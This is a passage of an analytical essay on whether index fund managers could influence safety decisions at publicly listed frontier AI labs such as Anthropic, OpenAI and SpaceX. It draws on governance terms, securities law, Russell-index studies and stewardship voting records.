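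### OpenAI before a listing

OpenAI's present structure would give public shareholders even less say over the board. In an October 2025 restructuring, the business became a public benefit corporation, a type of company that must pursue a stated public purpose as well as profit. OpenAI's nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, kept the right to appoint every director and replace them at any time, although it started with only about a quarter of the new company's shares.

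The restructuring also included safety terms that OpenAI negotiated with the attorneys general of Delaware and California. A safety committee of the foundation can order the business to hold back a model. On questions of safety and security, the business's directors must consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' financial interests. Formally, these terms protect safety more strongly than anything at either listed lab. But nearly the same people sat on the boards of the foundation and the business in October 2025, so the foundation might not judge the business very independently.

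OpenAI has filed only confidentially, so it is not yet clear which of these terms would survive a listing. It could keep the foundation's rights as they are and sell shares with no vote on directors. It could also create a special class for Altman or other insiders, as SpaceX and Anthropic did, or let public shareholders elect some of the directors. The two attorneys general would probably object if it tried to weaken the foundation. Index funds would have very little chance to bargain over these terms, because they have to buy the shares once OpenAI joins their indexes.

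### What companies must disclose

A listing also gives public shareholders rights that don't depend on their votes, the first of which is the right to information. On 7 October, loops complained that nobody outside Anthropic could read the agreement that governs the trust, and guessed that the listing might make it public. On 26 October, Anthropic published that agreement and the founders' agreement among the 33 exhibits to its registration statement.

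Anthropic also warns investors in its registration statement that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). Mowshowitz finds the warnings brief and thinks Anthropic plays down both the danger and its willingness to make sacrifices for safety. The company must now report quarterly and update its account of the risks. An index manager without AI specialists can at least compare the company's promises with its later reports.

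Under federal law, people who buy shares in an offering may recover losses if the registration statement was materially misleading, without having to prove that the company meant to deceive them. Those who buy later generally have to prove intent or recklessness.

If news that Anthropic had lied about its safety tests cut its share price by 10% from the 3 December level, the owners of the shares it sold would lose $13.6 billion. Settlements usually recover only a small part of such losses, but even recovering a tenth would cost Anthropic well over $1 billion.

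Such suits punish false statements, so they encourage a lab to be honest about safety without requiring it to be safe. A warning about catastrophe gives the company some protection, since investors can't easily claim that the risk was hidden from them. A specific promise carries more legal risk. If Anthropic told investors that independent evaluators had the access Amodei promised in September, then quietly withdrew it, a fall in the share price could give shareholders a strong case. Lawyers might therefore advise the company to promise less.

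Long-term owners gain less from these cases than they receive in compensation. The company pays the settlement, which lowers the value of its shares, so an index fund that still owns those shares pays part of its own compensation.

### Suing over the public benefit

Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people affected by its conduct, and its stated purpose. That purpose is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit.

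Anthropic's directors may therefore make decisions that cost shareholders money in order to protect everyone else, which directors of an ordinary company generally can't do. An index manager that wants a slower release doesn't have to argue that the delay would raise Anthropic's profits.

Only shareholders can sue to enforce the balancing duty, even though it exists partly for the public's benefit. Delaware normally requires the plaintiffs to own at least 2% of the company between them, but for a listed company, $2 million worth of shares is enough if that is less than 2%.

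At the price on 3 December, 2% of Anthropic was worth about $44 billion, while the alternative threshold of $2 million required only about 16,500 shares. Before the listing, only a very large investor or a coalition could have brought such a case. Now almost any pension fund with a direct holding can, as can a few wealthy individuals who pool their shares. The $2 million threshold is also much easier to meet than SpaceX's 3% threshold.

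Such a suit would be hard to win. Delaware law treats directors as having met the duty if their decision was informed and disinterested, and if someone of ordinary, sound judgment would approve it. If the board read the safety tests for a new model, heard from critics and released the model anyway, a court would almost certainly let the decision stand. A board that never looked at the tests would be at greater legal risk.

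Money damages are also unlikely, because Delaware law by default doesn't treat a failure to balance these interests as bad faith or disloyalty. Shareholders could ask a court to stop a release, but they would have to learn of the danger and act beforehand. The most realistic benefit is probably that directors keep better records of how they considered a risk, and perhaps consider it more carefully as a result.

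An investor who thinks Anthropic sacrifices too much profit can also sue to enforce the duty, with the same $2 million stake. That investor would face the same deferential standard, so directors have a good deal of discretion to give profit more or less weight.

### Founders and trustees as guardians of safety

The terms at both labs give index funds no way to force a decision. Whether that makes a catastrophe more likely depends on who would otherwise have the power. Anthropic calls its founders "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission", and KSL reports that the structure shields the company from investor pressure.

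This argument has some force, because index funds would not control a lab with one vote per share either. Suppose that such funds eventually owned 17% of Anthropic, close to the highest estimate given earlier, and all wanted a costly delay. To win a majority, they would need the support of investors holding about 40% of the remaining shares. Many of those investors would be employees or others with much of their wealth in AI, and some would have bought in because they expected fast growth. A hedge fund might well find it easier to win a majority for faster releases than index funds would for slower ones.

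A universal owner who cares about AI risk might therefore prefer Anthropic's structure to one with equal votes. The trustees lose no money when the lab slows down, so on the earlier calculation they should accept a restraint for even the smallest reduction in risk. The founders have a financial reason to resist restraint, since most of their wealth is in one company. But each founder's shares were worth about $29 billion on 3 December, and a founder who plans to give away 80% of that may care more about surviving, or about a place in history, than about the rest.

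SpaceX is a much weaker example. Musk has as much protection from shareholders as Anthropic's founders do, but SpaceX has no trust that chooses directors and no public benefit duty. His pay also rewards growth, since 300 million of his restricted shares depend on targets for SpaceX's market value and on putting 100 terawatts of data centres into space. Joel Shulman, a fund manager who owns SpaceX shares, told Reuters that he would rather have Musk "making these decisions", but the talents he cited, for building new things and creating wealth, give little reassurance about trusting Musk with a dangerous technology.

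Even Anthropic, despite its independence from shareholders, is unwilling to slow down alone. According to Mowshowitz's reading of the prospectus, the company will give outside evaluators access whether or not other labs do, but will limit the pace of its development only if the rest of the industry does too. Its central plan is to use AI to build better AI, and it expects to lose to its rivals if that plan fails. The founders and the trust could choose a different course without asking public shareholders, but fear of competitors seems to limit them more than fear of investors does, and a charter can do little to change that.

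Index managers can still try persuasion. A large vote against a director would be embarrassing even if the founders' votes decided the result, particularly if most independent shareholders opposed the director. At Anthropic, index managers could also take their concerns to the trustees, who can replace most of the board and have no shares to protect. The trustees don't have to listen, but their explicit duty to consider humanity's long-term benefit may make them more receptive than a founder with 84% of the votes.

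## Natural experiments: what happens to companies when index funds own more of them

Index funds hold a minority of the shares at almost every company, so their influence usually depends on persuasion and on how other investors vote. Comparing companies with high and low index fund ownership doesn't show whether the funds have influence, because they own more of companies whose shares trade freely, and those companies may have better boards for other reasons. Economists have therefore looked for situations in which index fund ownership varies nearly by chance.

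### The line between two indexes

Until 2006, Russell ranked US companies each year by their total market value at the end of May. The 1,000 largest went into the Russell 1000 and the next 2,000 into the Russell 2000. The companies ranked 1,000th and 1,001st were almost the same size, so a small change in share price could have put either one in the other index.

Moving between the Russell 1000 and the Russell 2000 changes how much of a company index funds own, because the Russell 2000 has more money tracking it relative to its size. *Passive Investors, Not Passive Owners* (Appel, Gormley and Keim, 2016) cites estimates that funds tracking the Russell 2000 held $38.9 billion in 2004, enough to own about 3.1% of every company in it. Funds tracking the Russell 1000 held $84.9 billion, but its companies were worth ten times as much, so those funds owned only 0.7% of each. A company that moved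 from the Russell 1000 to the Russell 2000 should therefore have gained about 2.4 percentage points of index ownership. The paper found a gap of 2.1 points that year.

If the companies near the line are otherwise alike, and index membership affects governance only through index funds, later differences in their governance should come from those funds. Membership could also affect governance in other ways, for instance by attracting analysts' attention, but Appel and colleagues found no extra analyst coverage at the top of the Russell 2000.

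### Better governance on paper

Appel and colleagues studied the 250 companies on each side of the line from 1998 to 2006. They measured the effect of raising index ownership by one standard deviation, a common measure of how much companies differ, which here was a little over 2% of a company's shares. An increase of that size had these effects:

- The share of independent directors rose by about 0.7 standard deviations.
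- The yearly chance of removing a poison pill rose by about 3.5 percentage points, compared with an average of 4%. A poison pill is a takeover defence that lets a board dilute anyone who buys too many shares.
- The yearly chance of easing limits on shareholders' right to call a special meeting rose by about 2.5 points, compared with an average of 0.6%.
- The likelihood of having multi-class shares fell by about one standard deviation.

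The special-meeting result looks too large. Being in the Russell 2000 raised index ownership by about half a standard deviation, so the result implies that it added about 1.2 percentage points to the yearly rate of special-meeting changes. That rate averaged 0.6% across both sides of the line, so nearly every change would have had to happen on the Russell 2000 side.

Appel and colleagues think index funds brought about these changes through their votes. Where index funds owned more, support for managers' proposals fell by about 0.75 standard deviations. Support for shareholders' proposals on governance rose by about half a standard deviation, though that result is statistically weaker.

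The effect on board independence was about four times as large before 2003 as afterwards, when the stock exchanges began to require a majority of independent directors. Index funds seem to have moved companies towards a standard that was about to become compulsory. Fund managers could also ask for such changes by form letter. Vanguard's chief executive at the time said that it had sent companies 923 letters in 2013, that 358 of them asked for specific changes in governance, and that 80 companies had made substantive changes.

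Appel and colleagues found no effect on research spending, capital investment, acquisitions or debt, and little effect on executives' pay. This is the most important result in the study for an AI lab, because decisions about what to build, how fast to build it and how much to spend on testing are more like decisions about a research budget than decisions about a poison pill.

Index funds may also help other investors to press a company. *Standing on the shoulders of giants* (Appel, Gormley and Keim, 2017) found that activists were more likely to win board seats or force a sale of the company when index funds owned more of it. According to the summary of these results in *Passive Investing and Corporate Governance* (Fahlenbrach, 2019), activists won more settlements, but no more of the contests that went to a vote. Companies apparently settled because they feared losing. An activist at an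 AI lab, though, might push for faster releases.

### Worse results on costly matters

*Do Exogenous Changes in Passive Institutional Ownership Affect Corporate Governance and Firm Value?* (Fahlenbrach and Schmidt, 2017) reached a more negative conclusion using the same pair of indexes. It studied US companies from 1993 to 2010 and looked at decisions that outsiders find hard to judge. After index ownership rose, chief executives were more likely to gain a second title, such as chairman or president. Companies appointed fewer new independent directors, and existing ones stayed longer. Share prices also reacted worse to merger announcements, which suggests that investors thought managers were making worse deals.

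Fahlenbrach and Schmidt don't think their results contradict the earlier ones. An index manager can oppose poison pills at every company with one written policy, but to judge a merger it has to study the company and the deal. More index ownership could therefore improve the things that are easy to check and weaken supervision of everything else. If so, index funds would be better at getting a lab to appoint independent directors than at getting it to delay a dangerous model.

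One result does conflict directly. Appel and colleagues found no link between index ownership and whether the chief executive also chaired the board.

### More votes with management

*Do Index Funds Monitor?* (Heath, Macciocchi and colleagues, 2018; final version 2022) compares how index funds and active funds voted at the same shareholder meetings from 2004 to 2018. Three of the economists who estimated the cost of engagement had earlier written this broader study with Roni Michaely. The two kinds of fund voted almost identically when a company's managers agreed with Institutional Shareholder Services, the largest firm that advises investors on voting. When managers and the adviser disagreed, index funds were 10.1 percentage points more likely than active funds to side with the managers.

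This comparison doesn't depend on the Russell line. Because both kinds of fund voted on the same questions, differences between companies can't explain the gap. Index funds still opposed managers on about 46% of the disputed items. Those that charged an extra 0.25% a year were 7.2 percentage points less likely to side with managers, which fits the argument that low fees weaken funds' incentives.

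Private talks might explain the gap if index funds had settled their objections before the vote. Heath and colleagues point out that such talks could explain support for managers' proposals, but not opposition to proposals from other shareholders. Index funds favoured managers on both, by 11.6 points on managers' proposals and 6.9 points on shareholders' proposals.

Heath and colleagues' second test again used the Russell indexes, this time from 2007 to 2016. Russell had by then added a buffer around the line between the indexes, so a company switched only if it moved well past the line. The test compared companies that had moved just far enough to switch with those that had fallen just short. Moving to the Russell 2000 raised index funds' stake by about 1.3% of the company and lowered active funds' stake by 2.2%. The link between executives' pay and the share price then weakened by about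 a third, while their total pay rose by more than half. Shareholder proposals became 17% less likely to pass.

| What the studies measured | Appel and colleagues, 1998–2006 | Fahlenbrach and Schmidt, 1993–2010 | Heath and colleagues, 2007–2016 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent directors | Larger share of the board | Same share, fewer new appointments | Smaller share of the board |
| Poison pills | More removals | Not studied | No effect |
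| Limits on special meetings | More removals | Not studied | No effect |
| Multi-class shares | Less common | Not studied | No effect |
| Chief executive | No clear effect on pay or on also being chairman | More likely to gain a second title | Higher pay, less tied to the share price |
| Mergers | No effect on acquisitions | Worse reception from investors | Not studied |

The studies may disagree partly because different investors sold to the index funds. In the test by Heath and colleagues, index funds replaced active funds, which vote against managers more often than index funds do. Appel and colleagues found no fall in active funds' holdings, so the index funds in their study must have replaced other investors, perhaps ones even friendlier to managers than index funds are. At the labs, many of the sellers will be employees and early investors, and neither study covers index funds replacing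 those holders.

### The dispute over which companies are near the line

The larger disagreement is about method. Russell uses a company's total market value in May to decide which index it joins, then uses the value of its free float in June to set its weight in that index. Russell doesn't publish its May figures, so many researchers used the June weights to identify companies near the cutoff between indexes.

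This can produce a badly matched comparison. Fahlenbrach gives the example of CNH Global, a farm machinery maker that ranked 412th by total value in 2010 but 973rd by weight, because the carmaker Fiat owned 89% of it and so very few of its shares counted as float. A researcher using weights would have placed it near the line, although it was nowhere close to changing index. The bottom of the Russell 1000 contains many such companies with a dominant owner, while companies at the top of the Russell 2000 have widely held shares.

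Wei and Young (2024), in *Selection Bias or Treatment Effect?*, examined how much this matters, using data from 1996 to 2006. When they sorted companies by the June weights, those on the Russell 1000 side of the line were worth $726 million more than those on the other side. Institutional ownership already differed between the two groups in March, three months before Russell drew the line, and the gap was about the same size in September, so joining an index can't have caused it. When Wei and Young rebuilt the May ranking from public prices, the gap in total institutional ownership disappeared.

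Appel, Gormley and Keim accept much of this in their reply, *Identification Using Russell 1000/2000 Index Assignments* (2024). In 2016, they had already found no effect on total institutional ownership. They say the share held by index funds does change at the cutoff between the two indexes, and another researcher, Simon Glossner, confirmed this with both methods.

But the 2016 study had also used June weights to choose its companies, although it controlled for total value and float. To see how much error this could cause, Appel and colleagues created artificial data in which joining the Russell 2000 raised index ownership by exactly one percentage point. Their method estimated this effect correctly with 250 or more companies on each side of the cutoff and overstated it with fewer. Choosing companies by their May value removed the error. They report that doing the same in the real data hardly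 changed the estimated effects on governance.

That is a reasonable defence of the method, but the result on multi-class shares is still hard to believe. Heath and colleagues calculate that it implies a fall of 16 percentage points in the proportion of Russell 2000 companies with such shares, or about 320 companies over the whole period. In their reconstruction of the data, only six companies changed their share structure. *Note on Russell-based Methodologies*, a later web page by one of the four, uses a smaller set of records and puts the implied number at about 135, compared with the same six actual changes.

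This criticism assumes the whole 16-point gap opened within a year. It could have built up slowly, because Appel and colleagues compared how many companies had multi-class shares, not how many had just removed them. But by their count, only about 0.9% of companies removed multi-class shares each year. Even if every removal had been on the Russell 2000 side, a 16-point gap would have taken about nine years to open. The study is therefore poor evidence that index funds persuade founders to give up control.

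Appel and colleagues also object to their critics' work. Fahlenbrach and Schmidt used changes in a company's size ranking to help predict its index ownership. But a company that has dropped several hundred places has usually had a bad year, which could itself lead to a bad merger. Appel and colleagues make a similar complaint about Heath and colleagues, because the companies they studied moved to the Russell 2000 after their share prices had fallen.

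The *Note* answers that the statistical model already removes every lasting difference between companies. This only partly answers the objection, because a new fall in the share price could both move a company across the line and change how it pays its executives. The bias is probably small, though, because all the companies were within 100 places of the edge of the buffer, and those that switched had similar returns in the previous year to those that stayed.

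On present evidence, index funds probably improve standard governance rules modestly or not at all. None of the three studies finds that index funds improved a difficult decision specific to one company.

A more recent study also suggests that simple, measurable requests can work, such as a call for more women on boards, which anyone can check by counting. *The Big Three and board gender diversity* (Gormley, Gupta and colleagues, 2023) estimated that after the three largest index managers began campaigning for this in 2017, US companies added at least two and a half times as many women directors in 2019 as in 2016.

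### Carbon emissions

Most of the governance changes in these studies are meant to benefit the company's own shareholders. Carbon emissions are a closer analogy to AI risk, because much of the damage falls on other companies and the public.

*The Big Three and corporate carbon emissions around the world* (Azar, Duro and colleagues, 2021) studied companies in MSCI's indexes from 2005 to 2018. Where the three largest index managers owned one standard deviation more of a company, its later emissions were about 2% lower. The link was strongest where the managers held a large stake, and where they were most likely to discuss the environment with the company. It also grew stronger as each manager publicly committed to acting on environmental issues.

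By itself this is a correlation, and the managers might have owned more of the companies that were going to cut emissions anyway. Azar and colleagues partly addressed this by comparing companies in the same country, industry and year, so a national carbon tax, for example, can't explain the result. They also looked at companies near the Russell line, and found lower emissions after membership of the Russell 2000 had raised the managers' holdings. This is better evidence that the holdings caused the lower emissions, but it relies on the same disputed experiment.

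Heath, Macciocchi and colleagues (2023), in *Does Socially Responsible Investing Change Firm Behavior?*, found that funds advertising themselves as socially responsible owned companies that polluted less, but that the funds' investment didn't make companies any cleaner. Index managers choose their holdings much less freely, so a link between their ownership and how companies behave should be less likely to come from which companies they picked.

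The 2% effect overstates the benefit to the world if some companies merely sold their dirtiest operations. But even an effect that small would be valuable if it applied to AI. Suppose a lab has a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe that would halve the market, and index ownership lowers that chance by a fiftieth, to 4.9%. In the earlier illustration, that cut of 0.1 percentage points was worth $5 billion to the index manager's clients.

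However, it is much easier to make a small cut in emissions than a small change to a decision about releasing a model. An oil company can fix some leaks, report the tonnes saved and change nothing else. A lab can also improve its security gradually, but it either releases a model or holds it back, and mild pressure may never be enough to change that decision. The effect on carbon emissions also grew over time, which suggests that owning the shares isn't enough and that fund managers have to decide that the issue matters to them.

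### From mid-sized companies to the labs

The companies in the Russell test by Heath and colleagues were worth $2.5 billion on average. Index funds' estimated 1.3% stake in SpaceX is worth about $25 billion, ten times that. Index managers therefore have far more reason to pay attention to a lab than to a typical company near the Russell cutoff. The weak results for mid-sized companies may partly reflect how little time index managers spent on them, and in this respect the studies could understate the effect of index ownership on the labs.

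These natural experiments probably overstate how much influence index funds would gain from their votes at frontier AI labs. Suppose 47% of the votes at an ordinary company favour a shareholder proposal, and index funds with another 4% are undecided. Managers have good reason to listen to those funds, and may offer a compromise before the meeting. At SpaceX and Anthropic the same 4% would rarely matter, because the founders can defeat an ordinary proposal on their own.

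Only about 13% of the companies studied by Appel and colleagues had multi-class shares, so the average effects they found come mostly from companies whose managers could lose a shareholder vote. Any part of the effect caused by fear of losing would largely disappear at the labs. A founder might still respond to a good argument or to embarrassment, but the Russell studies don't separate those motives from fear of defeat.

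The studies also compare companies whose index ownership differed by only one or two percentage points. If index funds owned 8% to 15% of SpaceX by the end of 2027, as estimated earlier, the increase would be roughly four to seven times the standard deviation in Appel and colleagues' study. Multiplying the effects they found by that much gives impossible results, such as a board where more than 100% of the directors are independent.

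The labs won't provide a natural experiment of their own either. They are much too large to fall near the Russell line, and only two of them are on the market. Index funds would buy many of a lab's shares at once when it joined the S&P 500, but comparing its behaviour before and after wouldn't isolate the effect of their ownership. A lab can't join until it has made a profit for a year, and a profitable lab can afford more caution whoever owns its shares.

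## Staffing figures and voting records: how index managers treat founder-controlled companies

Index managers have almost no voting record at SpaceX or Anthropic yet, so the best guide to their behaviour there is how they staff their stewardship teams and how they vote at other companies with powerful founders. Meta, Alphabet and Tesla are the closest comparisons because they also develop advanced AI.

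### One working day per company

BlackRock had 16 people working on stewardship in 2009. It now has more than 60 for its index funds and another 13 for its active funds, according to BlackRock (2026). Vanguard's team had roughly 60 people in the years before 2026 and State Street's had 20 to 25, though both figures are less certain than BlackRock's.

The table combines these headcounts with workloads from BlackRock's *2026 Global Voting Spotlight* (2026), which covers July 2025 to June 2026, and from Vanguard's *2025 Annual Report Investment Stewardship* and State Street's *Stewardship report 2025* (2026). Figures marked "est." assume the manager votes at as many meetings per company as BlackRock does. Staff time assumes 220 working days a year. The last row uses the headcounts in Bebchuk and Hirst's 2019 paper, which were 45 for BlackRock, 21 for Vanguard and 12 for State Street.

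| | BlackRock | Vanguard | State Street |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stewardship staff for index funds | More than 60 | About 60 | 20 to 25 |
| Companies voted at | 12,296 | 13,432 | 18,000 (est.) |
| Meetings voted at | 16,674 | 18,000 (est.) | More than 24,600 |
| Proposals voted on | 154,110 | 190,710 | About 217,700 |
| Engagements | 2,642 | 1,542 | More than 1,500 |
| Working days per company, latest | 1.1 | 1.0 | 0.3 |
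| Working days per company, 2019 paper | 0.9 | 0.35 | 0.2 |

The teams have grown, especially Vanguard's, but BlackRock and Vanguard still have only about one working day a year for each company, and State Street has about two hours. In that time staff must read the company's filings, assess its directors and pay plan, cast a dozen or so votes and hold any meetings. These figures overstate the time available, because the teams include people who handle data, communications and reports to clients.

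Much of the work also falls in a few weeks of spring. According to its *Global Asset Stewardship Activity Report Q2 2025* (2025), State Street voted at more than 12,600 meetings between April and June 2025. That was about half of its total for the year. Each member of a team of 25 would have had to cover eight or nine meetings every working day. To manage its load, BlackRock has an outside vendor recommend votes on routine items under BlackRock's guidelines, while its own analysts decide the contentious ones.

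### More time for the largest holdings

These averages matter less because the managers largely focus on their biggest holdings. In the year to June 2026, BlackRock held talks with 2,018 companies. They were a sixth of the companies at which it voted but made up about 70% of the value of its clients' shares. In 2025, Vanguard talked to 642 of the 4,016 US companies at which it voted. Its funds had $5.0 trillion in those 642, an average of nearly $8 billion each, and $2.2 trillion in the rest, an average of about $650 million each.

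If BlackRock spent a third of its stewardship team's time on its 100 largest holdings, each would get 44 working days a year. That would be enough to read a lab's safety reports, question its directors and consult outside evaluators. BlackRock has about 24,900 employees, so it could easily afford a full-time AI specialist. Small teams are therefore a poor explanation for weak stewardship of three labs, although they explain a lot about how managers treat other companies.

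However, the labs may not be among the top 100 for some time. State Street's stake in SpaceX was worth only about $2.7 billion in November, because so few of the company's shares trade freely. Georgeson, which advises companies on shareholder votes, notes that State Street, under its 2026 policy, considers its resources and the size of its holding when applying its principles in different markets.

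Companies also start most engagements with BlackRock, by its own account, and State Street says its talks typically take place at the company's request. A lab can easily get a meeting about its board or pay plan, but it may never have to discuss its safety tests if it doesn't want to.

Vanguard's *Investment Stewardship 2024 Annual Report* recorded 1,931 engagements with companies, and the total fell by a fifth in 2025. That year, new guidance from the markets regulator gave large shareholders a legal reason to be careful about pressing companies. BlackRock's total rose from 2,373 in calendar 2025 to 2,642 in the twelve months to June 2026, so the caution may have eased there.

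### Who would judge AI risk

None of the three managers appears to have given anyone the job of judging how dangerous a lab's models are. BlackRock organises its talks with companies around five priorities: boards, strategy, pay, climate and nature, and companies' effects on people. AI is not one of them, though it can come up under strategy. When BlackRock met the hard-drive maker Western Digital in July 2025, they discussed AI as a source of demand for data storage. BlackRock says its team has experience in governance, finance, data, law, technology and policy, which would help it assess a lab's accounts and board more than its safety tests.

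Vanguard treats AI as a risk that boards should oversee, and it has noticed more companies looking for directors who understand the technology. In 2025, for example, it considered a shareholder proposal asking Apple to report on whether it acquired and used data for AI ethically. Vanguard spoke to Apple's managers and an independent director and read the company's published AI principles. It voted against the proposal because it concluded that Apple already disclosed much of what the proposal requested.

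That was a reasonable way to deal with a question about disclosure. At a frontier lab, it would probably produce the same answer nearly every time, because the labs publish long safety policies and test results. Anyone judging whether the tests were any good would have to look beyond those documents. ESG Dive reports that technology companies have been receiving proposals on AI governance, so the managers will have more chances to develop a view.

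The managers' definitions of stewardship also leave out most of what a universal owner would want. BlackRock says it does not use stewardship to seek "outcomes related to economies and societies as a whole", which it considers the job of governments. Vanguard says its teams do not try to influence companies' strategic or operational decisions. State Street will not support a shareholder proposal if the company doesn't consider the topic material, or if the proposal appears to impose a change of strategy, such as phasing out a product.

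A proposal to delay a dangerous model would conflict with all three positions. A request for better information about catastrophic risk is more likely to succeed, since Anthropic's own prospectus lists that risk and State Street could hardly call it immaterial. Companies sometimes act differently from their stated policies, and these statements serve partly to reassure regulators and politicians. But BlackRock also judges its engagements by whether they improved its understanding or its voting, so it can count a meeting as a success even if the company changes nothing.

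A shareholder proposal at State Street's own annual meeting asked for a report on the conflict between company executives and State Street's diversified clients, who might gain if companies imposed fewer social and environmental costs on others. It won 7.74% of the vote, according to *State Street Corporation*, a page published by PRI, an investor network backed by the United Nations.

### Two stewardship teams under one roof

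BlackRock and Vanguard have each divided their stewardship between two teams. At BlackRock, one team covers index funds and the other covers active funds. Vanguard's division is more unusual because both of its new teams vote on behalf of index funds. The two Vanguard teams have worked separately since 12 January 2026, and one of them talked to 263 companies in its first quarter, according to Vanguard (2026).

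According to Vanguard, that team votes the shares held by Vanguard's global index funds and its funds that invest in other funds, as well as most of Vanguard's shares outside the United States. Vanguard says the other team votes the shares of index funds that follow one sector or one style of company, such as fast-growing companies, and those of funds run by computer models.

Vanguard says it wants more varied voices in corporate voting. Smaller blocks of votes may also reduce its exposure to legal and political attack. But splitting the votes has drawbacks for a universal owner, because two teams now have to read the same lab's documents and neither can commit all of Vanguard's votes. If one team controlled 0.7% of a lab's votes and the other 0.3%, and they voted on opposite sides, their net effect would be 0.4% instead of 1%.

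How Vanguard divides funds between its two teams may also matter for AI, because clients of technology and growth funds have less reason to want caution than clients of broad funds. Separate teams could in principle vote differently for the two groups, which would let the broad funds behave more like universal owners. Nothing suggests that Vanguard intended this, and both teams' policies focus on returns from each company.

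### Letting savers choose how to vote

Voting choice programmes let investors in a fund choose the policy the manager follows when voting their part of the fund's shares. More than 900 funds offered such programmes in the year to June 2026, up from about 400 a year earlier, according to figures from Broadridge, a company that processes shareholder votes (cited in Randall 2026, *Shareholder support rebounds even as proxy proposals hit new low*).

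BlackRock has the largest voting-choice programme by assets. In June 2026, clients with $3.96 trillion of its $8.79 trillion in index shares could choose how their shares were voted, and those with $923 billion did. State Street offers this choice on more than 80% of its eligible index shares. State Street (2025) reported that the number of US fund investors who had adopted its programme had risen by 63%, and that investors worldwide could choose among up to 11 outside voting policies.

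Vanguard's programme reaches the largest number of ordinary savers. The number taking part rose from 82,000 in 2025 to 507,000 in 2026, and the money involved rose from $9 billion to $151 billion, according to Vanguard (2026). The $151 billion is still under 4% of the roughly $4 trillion eligible. The table gives the share of participating money behind each policy. The ESG policy gives more weight to environmental and social issues, and the wealth-focused policy reflects scepticism about them.

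| Policy | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vote as the company's board recommends | 17% | 30% | 24% | 38% |
| Egan-Jones wealth-focused policy | Not offered | Not offered | 23% | 22% |
| Glass Lewis ESG policy | 45% | 24% | 18% | 12% |
| Vanguard's own policy | 36% | 43% | 35% | 28% |
| Copy other shareholders' votes, or don't vote | 2% | 2% | 1% | 1% |

The ESG policy's share has fallen by almost three-quarters since 2023, while the board's recommendations have become the most popular choice. The number of participants has changed so much that the columns cover different people, so the figures don't show that savers have turned against shareholder pressure. The money behind the ESG policy grew from about $1.6 billion in 2025 to $18 billion in 2026. Nearly 80 employers that run retirement plans also take part, on behalf of more than a million workers, and an employer may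 well prefer a policy that sides with company boards. Among savers under 30 with Vanguard accounts, 38% chose the ESG policy, compared with 16% of those aged 62 to 80.

If Vanguard's eligible funds had 100 votes at a lab, about 3.8 would now follow investors' choices, including 1.4 that would go with the board and 0.8 that would follow the wealth-focused policy. A safety proposal that Vanguard supported and the board opposed would lose 2.2 votes through the programme if the wealth-focused policy also opposed it. If Vanguard opposed the proposal instead, savers who chose the ESG policy might add about 0.5 votes in favour. So the programme has barely changed Vanguard's power so far, and the change slightly favours boards. That could matter more in 2027, when Vanguard extends the choice to all its US share index funds. Investors have already picked policies for another $120 billion.

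No policy on Vanguard's list is about AI, so a saver who worries about an AI catastrophe cannot choose one that reflects that concern. Big institutions have more freedom. BlackRock offers them 16 outside policies, and those with separate accounts can write their own. A pension fund with strong views on AI could vote its shares in a lab as a universal owner, instead of leaving the votes to a manager that disclaims that role. This part of voting choice supports the hopeful argument best, because it gives votes to the investors who would bear the losses. It also weakens the manager's influence, since BlackRock no longer decides the votes on about a tenth of its index shares.

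### How often the managers oppose a company

Index managers usually vote as company management recommends, which is unsurprising since most proposals are uncontroversial. BlackRock did so on about 88% of all proposals in the year to June 2026. State Street did so on about 82% of management's proposals and 92% of shareholders' proposals in 2025, and on 96% of shareholders' proposals in the first quarter of 2026, according to its *Asset Stewardship Activity Report* (2026).

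Environmental and social proposals get far less support than others. BlackRock supported 87 of 664 shareholder proposals on governance but only one of 318 on climate, nature or companies' effects on people. Vanguard supported none of the 241 environmental and social proposals voted on at US companies in 2025. State Street's support for sustainability proposals fell to about 6%, the lowest in at least seven years (Morrison, 2026, *State Street Reports on 2025 Stewardship Activity*). Follow This, a campaign group that files climate proposals, calculated that BlackRock supported climate resolutions at one-ninth of the market's average rate in the 2025 season.

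The quality of the proposals partly explains this. Campaigners sometimes ask for changes that would micromanage a company, and 61 of the proposals BlackRock opposed would have had companies do less about such risks. But BlackRock's most common objection was that the company already had a process to deal with the problem. Every frontier lab has a process for dealing with dangerous models, so a manager that accepts the existence of a process as an answer avoids the disputed question of whether the process works.

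When the proxy adviser Institutional Shareholder Services recommended voting against management on a shareholder proposal in 2025, BlackRock still sided with management about 77% of the time. In Heath and colleagues' data for 2004 to 2018, index funds sided with management on roughly 54% of disputed items. The two figures cover different kinds of proposal, so the gap may overstate how much more deferential index managers have become.

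Managers are more willing to resist when a company wants to withdraw a commitment. In April 2026 the oil company BP asked shareholders to cancel two earlier resolutions that required it to report on its climate strategy. BlackRock abstained because it couldn't tell what BP would disclose if they were cancelled. About 47% of votes supported the cancellation, which needed 75%. On the same day BlackRock voted against a shareholder proposal for more disclosure about new oil and gas projects. The labs can currently change their safety commitments without a shareholder vote. If they needed shareholder approval to weaken one, index managers might make that harder.

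Index managers expect less of founder-controlled companies. BlackRock generally wants independent directors to make up a majority of a board, but accepts a third at a controlled company. It still uses its votes at controlled companies when the rules let minority shareholders affect the result. At Klabin, a Brazilian paper company, local rules let minority shareholders elect some directors without the controlling shareholder's vote. BlackRock supported two of their candidates in April 2026. Both won, and the number of independent directors rose from two to four out of 14. Neither SpaceX nor Anthropic reserves any board seats for its public shareholders.

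Where no such rule exists, an index manager can firmly oppose a company's directors and still achieve little. At Volkswagen, where the Porsche and Piëch families hold most of the votes, State Street voted against supervisory board members who had served during the company's scandals. It also told Volkswagen that it wanted more independent directors, and the company acknowledged the point.

### Equal votes at Meta and Alphabet

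Shareholders have repeatedly proposed that Meta and Alphabet, Google's parent company, give every share one vote. Mark Zuckerberg holds about 61% of the votes at Meta with roughly a seventh of its shares. Larry Page and Sergey Brin together hold a little over half the votes at Alphabet. Both boards recommend voting against the proposals, and the founders have enough votes to defeat them.

Total support is therefore a poor measure of what other shareholders want. At Meta the proposal has usually won about 25% to 28% of the vote. If other shareholders cast four-fifths of their votes, they account for about a third of the total and Zuckerberg for two-thirds. Support of 27% then means that about 80% of the votes they cast were in favour. The table applies the same calculation to Alphabet, where early insiders besides the founders also own shares with extra votes.

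| | Meta | Alphabet |
|---|---|---|
| Founders' share of all votes | About 61% | About 51% |
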